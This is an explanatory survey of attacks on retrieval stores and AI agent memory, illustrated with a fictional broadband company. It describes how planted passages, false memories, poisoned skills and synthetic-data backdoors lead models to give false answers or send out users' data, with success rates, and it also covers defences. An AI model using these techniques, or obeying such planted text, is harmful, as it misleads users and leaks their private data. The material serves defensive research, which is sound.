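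Newer language models don't reliably resist a planted passage once they receive it. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) planted one passage of at most 100 words per question and tried five kinds of passage on eight models. On GPT-5.2, an instruction-style passage succeeded 91% to 99% of the time across three sets of questions. On GPT-5.5, that passage succeeded 53% to 57% of the time, but one that presented the false answer as a recent update reached 69% to 91%. The paper's own design names the correct answer and dismisses it as an old mistake. Leaving out that denial cut its success by 17 percentage points on average. The full design was the most successful attack on a small Mistral model but one of the weaker ones on GPT-5.5, so a company that tests its assistant against one kind of passage learns little about how it handles the others.

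These figures probably overstate the harm somewhat. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any response that contained the attacker's answer, even if it mentioned that answer only to reject it. They also used only questions that the system answered correctly without poison.

Giving the model more to read makes poisoning less effective but doesn't prevent it. *Architecture Matters* (2026) tested a system that read about 2,600 genuine passages and a single poisoned one, and the attack still succeeded on roughly a quarter of the questions the system could answer. The search had worked, so all the remaining failures came from how the model weighed the evidence. The experiment couldn't separate the benefit of the extra passages from that of the system's more elaborate processing.

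Fenwick's store is a good target by these standards. It may contain only one help article with the real refund number, and a fraudster could outnumber it with several forum threads. Customers also tend to ask about refunds in predictable words.

### Three ways to attack a store

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, give formal definitions of membership inference, content leakage and poisoning for retrieval stores.

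They define membership inference as a game. A coin toss decides whether a document comes from inside the store or outside it. The attacker sends a question, sees the answer and the document, and guesses which it was. The store protects membership if no attacker can do noticeably better than chance:

$$\left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}]-\tfrac12\right|\le\delta$$

where δ is negligibly small.

Leakage occurs when a sensitive passage *s* appears word for word in the answer *y*, written *s* ⊆ *y*. Poisoning succeeds when the search for a target question *q*\* returns at least one planted document:

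$$R(q^*,\,D\cup D_{\text{poi}})\cap D_{\text{poi}}\neq\varnothing$$

Here *R* is the search, *D* the original store and *D*poi the planted documents.

The definition of leakage is narrower than the harm it stands for, since an assistant can give away an address in its own words without meeting it. The definition of poisoning is broader than the harm because it requires only the retrieval condition, not the generation condition. A system that retrieves a planted passage and ignores it therefore still counts as poisoned.

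Arzanipour and colleagues also sort attackers by whether they can see inside the system and whether they know any of its data. They call an attacker like the former partner an aware observer, because he sees only the system's answers but knows the customer's name and her old address.

### Copying text out of the store

An attacker can extract training text only if the model memorised it, and usually only after many attempts. By contrast, a retrieved passage appears in full in the model's input, and models are very good at copying from their input. The attacker's query therefore only has to name a topic, to steer the search towards useful passages, and get the model to repeat them.

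Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, showed that text can be extracted from a retrieval store with little effort. They filled a store with Wikipedia articles newer than their models' training data, so the models could only have copied the text from the store. Larger models copied more faithfully, and instruction tuning, which teaches a model to do as users ask, made copying much easier. They also tested 25 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT to which people had attached their own documents, and all 25 leaked text from those documents within two queries.

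With 100 queries they also recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book from a custom GPT (about 32,000 words) and 3% of a collection of 1,569,000 words (about 47,000 words). They got more text from the larger store, though a smaller share of it, so size gives little protection to any company whose customers can ask as many questions as they like.

Later attacks waste fewer queries. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) used each answer to estimate which topics the store covered, then aimed the next question at topics not yet reached. In stores of medical conversations, Enron emails and invented financial documents, 250 queries recovered between 574 and 711 different passages. Between 62% and 99.5% of the queries produced personal data such as phone numbers. The recovered text was almost identical to the original. By contrast, Furukawa and Oprea's attack on fine-tuned weights took tens of thousands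 of queries and returned mostly invented questions.

Lyu and colleagues used older models, such as Llama 2 and ChatGPT-4, and their systems had no built-in filters. A live product would probably leak less, though it is hard to estimate how much less. The strongest older attack in their comparison also recovered hundreds of passages, so the risk doesn't depend on their particular method.

### Keeping private passages private

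The most dependable defence against extraction is a permission check before the search. The software looks up who is logged in and searches only the chunks that person may read. Ordinary database code makes this decision regardless of what the user types, so no prompt can make the model reveal a forbidden passage, because that passage never enters its input. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats this authorisation as a separate layer from checks on where documents came from and filters on what the search returns.

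The access check depends on each chunk being labelled correctly. A chunk that mixes two customers' details has no correct label. If an assistant looks up everything with a staff member's permissions, there is effectively no check.

Defences work less well when the search can still reach private passages. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks against four such defences. A model that screened incoming questions stopped nearly all the attacks that openly asked for stored text, but it missed one that asked ordinary-looking questions and collected the information in paraphrase. A strict enough minimum similarity score for retrieved chunks reduced extraction to almost nothing, but it also made the search miss many passages that honest users needed.

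Checks on the output have similar gaps. Software can scan an answer for phone numbers or long matches with stored text before the customer sees it. This would catch crude copying but not a paraphrase, and a help assistant is supposed to repeat some stored text, such as the steps for resetting a router. The evidence on having the model summarise passages before it answers is mixed. Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that this reduced copying in every attack they tried, while Lyu and colleagues found little effect on theirs. Instructing the model not to reproduce its sources helps only slightly, according to Arzanipour and colleagues.

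For membership inference they suggest adding random noise to the similarity scores, which they present as a form of differential privacy. Differential privacy requires that, for any possible outcome, the probability with a document in the store be at most a factor *e*^ε times the probability without it, plus a small δ. But the search cannot return a document that isn't there. If the document's chance of being retrieved is *p* when it is present, the requirement becomes

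$$p \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\delta=\delta$$

A useful store needs a large *p* for relevant documents, so δ would also have to be large and the guarantee would be very weak. Noise may still make it harder for an attacker who sees only vague answers to guess whether a passage is in the store, but it can't hide a passage that the assistant quotes.

### Limiting what one passage can do

Permission checks don't stop a false post that every customer is allowed to read. The most promising defence against such posts is to have the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then take a vote. If each passage gets one vote, a planted passage can at most replace a vote for the correct answer with a vote for a false one, which narrows the correct answer's lead by two. If *m* planted passages are retrieved, the correct answer still wins as long as its lead without them was more than 2*m*.

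Zhurekbay and colleagues compared this method with four others. The table gives the success rate of the passage posing as a recent update, on a standard set of factual questions called Natural Questions:

| Defence | Mistral-7B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 83% | 82% |
| Reword the question before searching | 72% | 76% | 79% |
| Tell the model to be sceptical of passages | 74% | 24% | 20% |
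| Filter out passages that look inconsistent | 70% | 62% | 72% |
| Answer from passages separately, then vote | 16% | 15% | 20% |
| Weigh passages against the model's own knowledge | 51% | 66% | 4% |

Voting was the only defence that worked well on all three models. It did worse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from several passages, where up to 44% of attacks still succeeded. This is probably because a genuine passage often can't answer such a question on its own, so the planted answer has few competing votes. Fenwick's refund number raises the same problem, since perhaps only one genuine passage contains it. Voting also limits the influence of each passage, not each person, so an attacker can get more votes by posting five threads. Counting all the posts from one account as a single vote would help against an attacker who doesn't create several accounts.

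Weighing retrieved passages against the model's own knowledge was the best defence for GPT-5.2, but the questions were about public facts that the model could have learned in training. Companies build stores for information that the model doesn't have, such as Fenwick's refund number, so the model has no knowledge of its own to check those passages against.

A defence could also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing most questions, since a refusal usually counts as a failed attack, but this would make the assistant useless. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports that none of the papers it reviewed gave the share of refusals. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the same questions with and without poison and with and without each defence. They found that adding a defence sometimes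 produced the attacker's answer where it had not appeared before, and that the ranking of the defences changed with the criterion for success.

### Weights or store at Fenwick

| | Fine-tuning on the chats every Sunday | Keeping the material in a store |
|---|---|---|
| When a false refund number takes effect | After the next Sunday, if it survives among the other chats | As soon as the software adds the post to the store |
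| What the attacker must contribute | Probably dozens of chats or more, with doubtful results for a plain fact | Possibly one post, if the search finds it |
| Whether prompting reveals a customer's address | Unlikely for one person, and the answer may be invented | Almost certain if the search can reach her file, impossible if it can't |

In the refund number example, the retrieval store is quicker to poison than a trained model, but also much quicker to repair. The store also lets Fenwick treat its sources differently, which is difficult once a model has been trained on all of them. Fenwick could answer questions about payments only from articles by its own staff, and use the forum for router problems, where a bad tip does less harm.

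Whether the address stays private depends on the permission check. If Fenwick put every customer's chats in one searchable collection to help the assistant find similar cases, the former partner could ask about a wiring fault after a house move and might get back her account, including the address. That would be worse than training on the chats. If the check limited each customer to their own file, he would get nothing from hers.

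A retrieval store can supply the right refund procedure, but it is a poor way to teach Fenwick's model to ask better questions or write clearer explanations. Fenwick could teach those skills by training on chats after removing personal details, but that training would bring back some of the risk of poisoning.

The permission check also relies on customer records that may be out of date. If the couple once shared a broadband account and Fenwick still lists him as a joint holder, the software will work as designed and let him read the file.

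## How can one document corrupt an AI agent's memory?

Even with perfect permission checks on Fenwick's retrieval store, the fraudster's refund number could end up in its assistant's notes, because the assistant writes the notes itself. Suppose the assistant opens a forum thread containing the false number while helping a customer, then adds a line with that number to the shared guide. Every later conversation begins with that line in the model's context, even if someone deletes the thread.

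For a planted document to do harm through an agent's memory, the agent has to save the document's content, receive it again in a later session and act on it. The attacker has to get the content saved only once, whereas an injection that ends with the session has to succeed again in each new one.

### Four ways an agent writes a note

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways agents write to long-term memory. Outside text can get in through all of them.

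The simplest way to add something to an agent's memory is to ask the agent to remember it, and the agent stores the statement as given. Only the user is supposed to do this, but a web page can also do it through prompt injection.

Many agents also have standing instructions from their developer to save whatever seems relevant or important. The model selects what to save, so an attacker doesn't need to include a command. An invented office procedure in a document may be enough, because it looks worth saving.

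The software also has the model summarise a conversation when it ends or is about to overflow the context, and saves the summary as notes. The instructions for summarising usually don't tell the model to separate the user's words from text in web pages or files. Models tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can repeat a claim several times in different words. The attacker can also make a document long enough to force a summary while the claim is still in the context.

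Some agents also write skills, which are files of instructions that they create after finishing a task and follow when a similar task comes up. If an agent picked up a harmful step from a document during the task, that step can become part of the skill.

Each of these routes can lead the agent to treat untrusted text as its own knowledge. An instruction in a web page can be saved as a user preference, an invented procedure can be saved as a fact about the workplace, and a summary can mix both with the user's real requests. The stored note usually doesn't record where its content came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that reads a web page during a task and saves a note about it in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent recalls the note and sends the user's data to the attacker.

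Laundering can happen without any instruction to the agent. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes social media posts that exploit how memory systems attribute statements, so that a stranger's preference can end up in memory as the user's. An AI reviewer classed the posts as benign in all five scenarios in the paper.

### When a bad step becomes a habit

Skills need separate attention because they direct what the agent does, while stored facts only inform it. Dash and colleagues examined Hermes, an open-source agent that writes skills and keeps improving them. Hermes saves each new skill without any inspection.

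Suppose Fenwick's assistant worked the same way. It follows a troubleshooting guide from the forum, in which somebody has planted a step that sends the customer's account details to an outside "diagnostics" service. The other steps are sound and the router starts working, so the assistant saves the whole procedure as a skill for slow connections. The next time a customer complains about a slow connection, it runs the skill, and the router works again. The improvement process counts every step that ran without an error as validated and builds the next revision around those steps. A later revision may use the planted step's output, for example by quoting a reference number from the diagnostics service, and then removing the step would break the skill.

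Customers will eventually complain if an agent gives them a wrong phone number, but an extra step in a learned skill that does its damage elsewhere leaves them satisfied, so their honest feedback reinforces it. The agent also applies the skill to every task that fits its description, not only the one in which it learned the skill.

In Dash and colleagues' tests, Hermes saved the planted step in 58% of attempts, and in 62% of those cases the step influenced a later session. They checked only one follow-up session each time, so the claim that a poisoned skill grows more entrenched over many runs is inferred from how Hermes works and has not yet been measured.

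### How often a planted note takes effect

Dash and colleagues measured all four routes with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases. They ran it on Hermes and on OpenClaw, another open-source agent, and reported two rates. The write rate is the share of cases in which the agent's memory afterwards contained the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The later-influence rate is the share of successful writes after which the agent's response to a related request in a new session reflected the planted instruction.

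| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later influence | Hermes: written | Hermes: later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command in a document | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for the user to say yes to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition before a summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
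| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a skill | No skills of this kind | No skills of this kind | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Averaged over the two agents, the write rate was 50.46% and the later-influence rate was 41.05%. These averages describe neither agent well, since multiplying the two rates for each attack and then averaging over the attacks gives a success rate of roughly 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

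The gap comes from design choices that make Hermes a better assistant in ordinary use. Hermes saves more freely, summarises after only 2,200 characters, and loads its stored memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. Fenwick's shared guide is closer to Hermes because the assistant loads it every time. Other set-ups could give quite different rates, because Hermes and OpenClaw both ran on GPT-OSS-120B, and in some of the simulated settings the agent received the malicious text in a labelled block instead of fetching it.

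### Planted memories that wait

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models with "sleeper memory poisoning". A document causes the assistant to store a false memory about its user, which has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. The attacker controls only the document and never sees the later conversation. The researchers had one language model write and revise the attack text while another criticised the failures, until they had a single template that worked with many documents and false memories.

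When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored false memories about the user's preferences or beliefs in 99.8% of cases. It stored false memories meant to change what an agent does, such as where it uploads files, in 91.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant, at 64.2% and 6.5% respectively. The surrounding software also mattered, as GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when given the document format and memory instructions of a different company's assistant.

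After the write, success depended on whether the next conversation touched on the same subject:

| Stage | Preferences and beliefs, related request | Preferences and beliefs, unrelated request | Agent actions, related request | Agent actions, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory comes back | 90–95% | 3–8% | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| It changes the response, once back | 42–85% | 0–6% | 60–89% | 6–17% |
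| Whole chain, including the write | 41.0–73.9% | 0–1% | 3.0–66.0% | 0–5% |

The ranges cover six models. The low end of 3% for agent actions fits Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely stored those memories. An attacker has to guess what the victim will ask about, but a refund or a file upload is easy to guess.

The researchers also tried the attack by hand on live chat products, and it planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. They chose these cases from attacks that had already worked, so the counts show that real products are vulnerable but don't measure a typical success rate.

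A small calculation shows why a modest chance per session can still add up. Suppose the agent stores a planted note with probability 0.9, and that in each of five later sessions on the same subject there is a 0.3 chance that the note comes back and has its effect. The chance that it has no effect in any of the five is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The write happens only once, so it multiplies the rest:

$$0.9\times\left(1-0.7^5\right)\approx 0.9\times 0.83\approx 0.75$$

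The attacker succeeds at least once about three times in four, assuming the five sessions are independent. If three notes in ten took effect every time and the other seven never did, the average per session would still be 0.3, but only 27% of attacks would ever succeed, each in all five sessions. The expected number of bad sessions is 1.35 in both cases, but in the second case fewer users are harmed, each of them repeatedly.

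Real memory systems show both patterns. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five of them. They gave an agent sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, planted malicious text in the result of one tool call in the first task, and tracked the effects on later tasks. With Letta, the attacker succeeded in 15.3% of later tasks, and in at least one later task in 16.7% of sequences. Sequences averaged between seven and eight later tasks, so many more of them would have been affected if the attack had succeeded independently in each task. In Letta, the planted text usually either affected task after task or did nothing. With A-MEM, the effects were more scattered, appearing in 21.0% of later tasks and 45.7% of sequences.

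The researchers then had a model improve the malicious text for each memory system, using feedback from practice runs:

| Memory system | Planted text stored | Returned in later tasks | At least one later success, memory empty at first | At least one later success, long history and mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
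| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 39.8% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 66.7% | 45.2% |

Graphiti stored the malicious text every time but seldom returned it, because its searches return short statements of how things are related, and these often left the malicious text out. For the last column, the researchers first loaded memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation and drew the tasks from all four areas. This protected Letta completely and the others only in part. Genuine notes compete with planted ones for places in the model's context, so a well-used memory is harder to poison than a new one.

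The agents also made copies of the planted text. An agent that acts on a bad note writes a record of what it did, and that record may contain the same instruction. With the improved text, copies appeared in 37% to 63% of the later sessions in which any poison came back, depending on the system. Deleting the original note would have left these copies in place, and several notes with the same content can look like an established practice.

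### Companies already do this

The clearest evidence of memory poisoning in real use comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related web links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to make assistants favour the company. The companies put these prompts behind helpful-looking buttons, typically labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opens the user's own assistant with a request already typed in, which asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

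Every case came from a real business, not criminals, and one of the businesses sold security products. Free tools produce such links, and their makers advertise them as a way to improve a site's standing with AI assistants. The aim resembles that of websites that try to climb search rankings, but the result is a note in one person's assistant that only that person could find.

Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many assistants stored the notes. It found that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The figure of 31 companies is a minimum, since it covers only links in email that Microsoft could see. Microsoft also points out a consequence beyond advertising. An assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust the comments and forum posts on it, which anyone can write.

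These links complicate defences because they put the request in the box where users type. Software that trusts text from the user more than text from web pages would give the request the highest trust unless it detected that a link had filled in the box.

### Do laboratory rates apply to a busy agent?

Some of the highest success rates come from conditions that suit the attacker. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker is just another user of the same agent. One of the agents attacked answers questions about patients' medical records and saves each question, with its own reasoning, as an example for later. The attacker asks ordinary-looking questions about patient A and adds a false explanation that A's data is now in patient B's record. Over several rounds the attacker shortens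 the explanation until the agent has stored examples in which a normal question about A leads to B's record. A doctor who then asks about A may receive B's prescriptions.

Across three agents and four datasets, the agents stored the malicious reasoning in 98.2% of attempts and reproduced it for the victim's questions in 76.8%. But MINJA requires a memory that all users share, and in these tests two agents started with an empty memory and the third with four records. During the attack, other users also asked questions that were not about the victim. Dong and colleagues found that increasing the number of these questions from 25 to 100 lowered the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical dataset, but the rate stayed above 80% on another medical dataset and on a shopping agent.

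Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, started the medical agent with six genuine records, two of them about the victim. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to 0% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Real questions about the patient resembled the doctor's question more closely than the planted ones did, so the agent used them as its examples. When the agent could read ten records at a time instead of three, the success rate rose again, to 38% and 27% respectively, because the memory held so few records that the ten included planted ones. The study used one pair of patients and small, older models, so the direction of these changes matters more than the exact figures.

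This is good evidence against quoting MINJA's 76.8% as the risk to a working hospital system, but weaker evidence that a large memory makes an agent safe. An attacker can choose a subject the memory holds little about, such as a new patient or a question nobody has asked yet. Yang and colleagues' long histories reduced the attacks but did not stop them in four of the five systems.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the earlier work in *MemPoison*. Attacks such as MINJA assume that the agent stores everything, whereas many current systems extract the important points and rewrite them, which would destroy a carefully worded attack. Wang and colleagues designed a backdoor that survives rewriting. Its trigger looks like a person's or product's name, because models usually copy names unchanged, and a single statement ties the trigger to the malicious claim so that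 the system stores both together. They report success rates of up to 95%. Selective memory therefore removes one unrealistic advantage that attackers had in the laboratory, but attackers can adapt to it. Shared memory is also becoming more common. Wang and colleagues cite Claude Tag, an assistant in the workplace chat program Slack that serves everyone in a channel and builds one memory from their messages.

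MINJA's assumptions fit Fenwick's shared guide but not its customer files. A customer can add something to the guide only if the assistant judges it generally useful, and the guide probably has few lines about refunds to compete with a false one.

### Why injection filters miss a plausible lie

Many companies already scan incoming text for prompt injection, but these scanners can miss attacks on an agent's memory because they look for instructions aimed at the model. Dash and colleagues tested four scanners on their benchmark. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks that contained a command or other telltale wording, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. Retraining one of the other scanners on memory attacks closed the gap between the two kinds, but the retrained scanner caught fewer than half of either.

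Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found a wider gap. They sent agents malicious emails and calendar invitations, such as a message with a false new address for a colleague. Five agent designs, run on four models, stored about 98% of the planted material and acted on it in about 60% of tests. PromptArmor, this time running on GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 85% of the messages when they were worded as orders, but 6% when the same content was worded as polite statements or requests. A second scanner flagged no messages of either kind.

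Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested planted text that was simply false. He used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, and added three short invented exchanges for each of 120 questions. In one, the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of the true 20. A language model wrote these 360 false memories in one pass, without revision, and they made up 1.2% of the total. The share of questions the system answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

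His memory system screens everything before storing it and catches 83% of a standard set of hidden instructions, but it refused none of the 360. The wording of a sentence about playlists doesn't show that its number is wrong. To catch the error, the scanner would need to know the right number already, which would make the memory unnecessary. The same argument applies to any defence that looks only at the text. Pulipaka and colleagues' more hopeful results don't contradict it. A scanner in their tests located the malicious passages with high accuracy, but those passages had to persuade the assistant to store something, so they contained wording the scanner could detect.

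### Labels for where a note came from

A note's source may help identify a lie when its text can't. A system can label each note with its source when saving it, for example "user", "colleague" or "web page", and prefer notes from more trusted sources when it looks things up. *Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that about 80% of attacks succeeded against a memory system without this preference, and that adding it reduced the rate to zero. But the paper also reports that some attacks succeed again if the attacker can make a note look as if the agent wrote it.

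Karunanidhi's own system used source labels, and his tests show how hard it is to give them the right weight. Roughly, it scores each stored memory by adding its similarity to the question, multiplied by a weight *w*ₛ, to a trust value multiplied by a weight *w*ₜ. Memories from the user's own chats have a trust value of 0.7, and those from outside have 0. An outside memory therefore ranks above one of the user's own if its advantage in similarity satisfies

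$$\Delta_{\text{sim}} > \frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

The product shipped with weights of 0.15 and 0.60, which gave a threshold of 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of about 0.32 because they used the question's words, so the labels made no measurable difference.

Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 moved the threshold to 0.54, which the false memories couldn't reach. The share of correct answers recovered from 30% to 47.5%. But at that setting, an outside memory could hardly ever outrank even a loosely related one from the user's chats. Karunanidhi then tested the opposite case, with no attack, in which the true answers had come from outside. The system answered 86% of the questions correctly without the trust term and 4% with it. He argues that no weight in such a formula both stops a determined attacker and leaves honest outside information usable.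 He suggests reserving a limited share of the model's context for outside material instead, but he hasn't built this.

A label also has to stay accurate when the agent rewrites a note. If the agent summarises a web page and the system labels the summary as the agent's own work, the label helps the attacker. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) names this problem in its title, provenance being the record of where something came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* proposes fixing a note's origin label when the note is written, so that later rewriting can't raise its authority. According to Karunanidhi, the paper proves that a defence judging a note by its content or by the chain of notes behind it can always fail under laundering, and the paper's own design stopped every attack in its tests without loss of usefulness. The proof concerns whether a label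 can be trusted, and doesn't rule out errors in a correctly labelled note from a trusted colleague.

### Checks before and after writing

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences by whether they act before the agent writes a note, when it reads one back, or just before it acts on one. It is hard to stop an agent from saving a malicious note. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) describes an attack that used a document disguised as a company compliance memo. The agents saved the planted note in all 2,520 attack runs, and none of the tested defences prevented it, but whether the agents later carried out the harmful action varied.

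Instructions can make models save far fewer false memories. Pulipaka and colleagues marked outside text with tags and told the models not to form memories from it. GPT-5.5 then stored under 5% of the false memories about its user instead of nearly all, and Claude and Gemini stored none, but DeepSeek V4 still stored 79%. The researchers also used automatic search to refine a different set of instructions. These lowered Kimi K2.6's rate to 6%, but it rose to 65% when the researchers let the attack adapt to them. The refined instructions didn't stop models from saving what users directly asked them to save.

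Torres and colleagues added a separate judge. Their defence, AM-Sentry, has a language model score each proposed note, and then ordinary code decides whether to store it. The middle of its three levels uses two formulas:

$$U = 0.6u+0.4r,\qquad V = t\,(1-o)$$

Here *u* is how useful the note may be later, *r* is how reliable it seems, *t* is how much it resembles an instruction and *o* is how trustworthy its origin is, all from 0 to 1. The system stores the note if *U* is above 0.4 and *V* is below 0.6. Plain facts have a *t* of 0 and contact details 0.1, so their *V* can never exceed 0.1, even if the source is unknown. A note with Fenwick's false refund number could score a *u* of 1, which puts *U* at 0.6 or more however unreliable it seems, so the system would store it. This fits the results, in which agents running on Gemini still stored 70% to 84% of the polite payloads at this level.

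At the strictest level, a model checks each note against a seven-item list and rejects it outright if it could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. A second model then looks for signs that the note has manipulated the first. At this level, agents running on three of the four models stored an average of 15% of the malicious notes, while those running on the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, stored 77%. Torres and colleagues also tested a screen that reviews notes again when the agent retrieves them and drops any that contain instructions or contradict trusted information. With both screens, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on the three larger models and about 20% on Llama.

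The researchers measured how much the defence reduced performance on questions and tasks from a simulated working week. The strictest settings lowered F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer matches a reference answer, by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models in the main comparison, and the agents' choice of tools was hardly affected. Llama was an exception, because it blocked legitimate notes indiscriminately and so answered less well. These losses are small for a large drop in attacks. However, the attackers in the tests knew nothing of the defence, and the researchers chose the weights by intuition.

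A model that judges memories can also be confidently wrong. Sunil and colleagues had models rate how far to trust each proposed memory. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 it considered, which kept out anything malicious but left the agent's memory empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82, 54 of them malicious, and gave every one a perfect score, so filtering by trust score when the agent read them back would have removed none.

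Checking a new note against existing ones is one way to bring in knowledge from outside the text. It would catch a second refund number if the first was already in memory. But it doesn't help with subjects the memory doesn't cover, or show which of two conflicting notes is right. In AM-Sentry's checklist, a direct contradiction lowers the final score by at most 0.1, so it rarely determines the result by itself. This small penalty may be sensible for an office assistant, because deadlines and addresses change.

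Dash and colleagues suggest quarantining notes from doubtful sources. The system would keep them apart from normal memory, and the agent wouldn't load them automatically until something confirmed them. This avoids the total loss that Karunanidhi measured, since the information is kept. But as with voting on retrieved passages, the confirmation has to come from different people, not from several posts by one person.

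The remaining option is to ask the user, but this can go wrong. In the most successful attack on OpenClaw, the planted command took effect once the user said yes to something, as people often do in conversation, because that counted as consent. The software therefore has to ask for confirmation outside the conversation and show the exact note and its source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* includes a comparison with a filter that blocks risky notes unless their text says the user confirmed them, which an attacker could write into the note. Users can also inspect memories afterwards. Microsoft advises them to review the list that most assistants provide and delete anything they don't remember creating, though few people are likely to do so regularly.

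Fenwick could have a member of staff approve each new line in the shared guide, as Snowflake's design does with users' complaints. This would be worth doing because a mistake in the guide would reach everyone, and the guide would grow slowly enough for staff to keep up. The reviewer would need to see the forum thread next to the proposed line, because the line alone would look like ordinary advice about refunds. Nobody could review thousands of customer files by hand, so those would have to rely on labels and automatic checks, but a bad note in one would mislead only that customer.

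## How does the damage spread from one system to another?

Fenwick's assistant passes jobs to a second agent that schedules engineers, and the chats it writes could be used to train other models, at Fenwick or at the company that supplies the model. A false refund number could spread by either route. Researchers have shown that planted material can spread when one model trains on text another has written, and that unsafe behaviour can spread through messages between agents. Agents have also retrained the models they run on, which can move a secret from a file into the weights without any attacker. Most of these results come from small models or staged tests. How far the damage would spread in practice depends largely on how many copies each poisoned item produces.

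### One poisoned item and its copies

Suppose each poisoned item, such as a training record, a note or a message, causes *R* further poisoned items on average. The first item causes *R* more, those cause *R*² between them, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first item, is

$$1+R+R^2+R^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

With *R* = 0.5 the total is 2, and with *R* = 0.9 it is 10. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the spread continues until no systems are left to reach or somebody stops it.

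For agents that exchange messages, *R* is roughly a product of three quantities:

$$R = f\times c\times s$$

Here *R* = *f* × *c* × *s*, where *f* is the chance that an agent holding the item passes it on, *c* is the number of other agents that then receive it, and *s* is the chance that each of them takes it in. If *f* is 0.2, *c* is 10 and *s* is 0.3, then *R* is 0.6 and the expected total is 2.5 poisoned items. If the company connects its agents to twice as many others, the same attack has an *R* of 1.2, and after ten rounds of copying there would be about 32 poisoned items, with the number still growing. If a quarter of the recipients reliably reject the item, *R* falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and the expected total is 10.

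If the number of copies each item produces varies at random (following a Poisson distribution) around an average of 0.9, about 41% of chains end with the first item and more than half end by the second. A few long chains raise the average length to 10 items, so a company that tests its own system with a handful of trials could easily miss them.

### When one model writes another's training data

Developers now train models partly on synthetic data, text that other models have written. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025), Liang, Ye and colleagues tested whether poison survives this step. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on data in which 2% of the examples were poisoned. The poison taught it a false value for the mathematical constant *e*, a hostile opinion of a politician, or a preference for one technology company. They then gave the poisoned model ordinary questions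 and counted how many of its answers contained the planted text.

Ordinary poisoning hardly spread. One version made the model give the false value of *e* in every direct test, but the planted text appeared in only 0.22% of the synthetic answers. Liang and colleagues attribute this to how few queries touch on the poisoned subjects. They analysed more than 4.3 million queries from public training sets and found that at most 0.24% of those in any set did. An attacker who poisons a model's statements about refunds cannot make the next developer ask it about refunds, and poisoning more of the original data doesn't change that.

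Their own attack, VIA, avoids the problem by putting the planted text inside ordinary answers on unrelated subjects. The model learns to insert that text into answers to unrelated questions, including those a developer uses to generate synthetic data. The table gives the share of synthetic answers that contained the planted text.

| Method | False value of *e* | Opinion of a politician | Preferred company |
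|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoned answers | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.06% |
| VIA, text at the start of each answer | 0.16% | 1.30% | 0.36% |
| VIA, text at random points | 40.38% | 65.14% | 66.74% |
| VIA, text at points chosen by a search | 62.38% | 85.64% | 87.82% |

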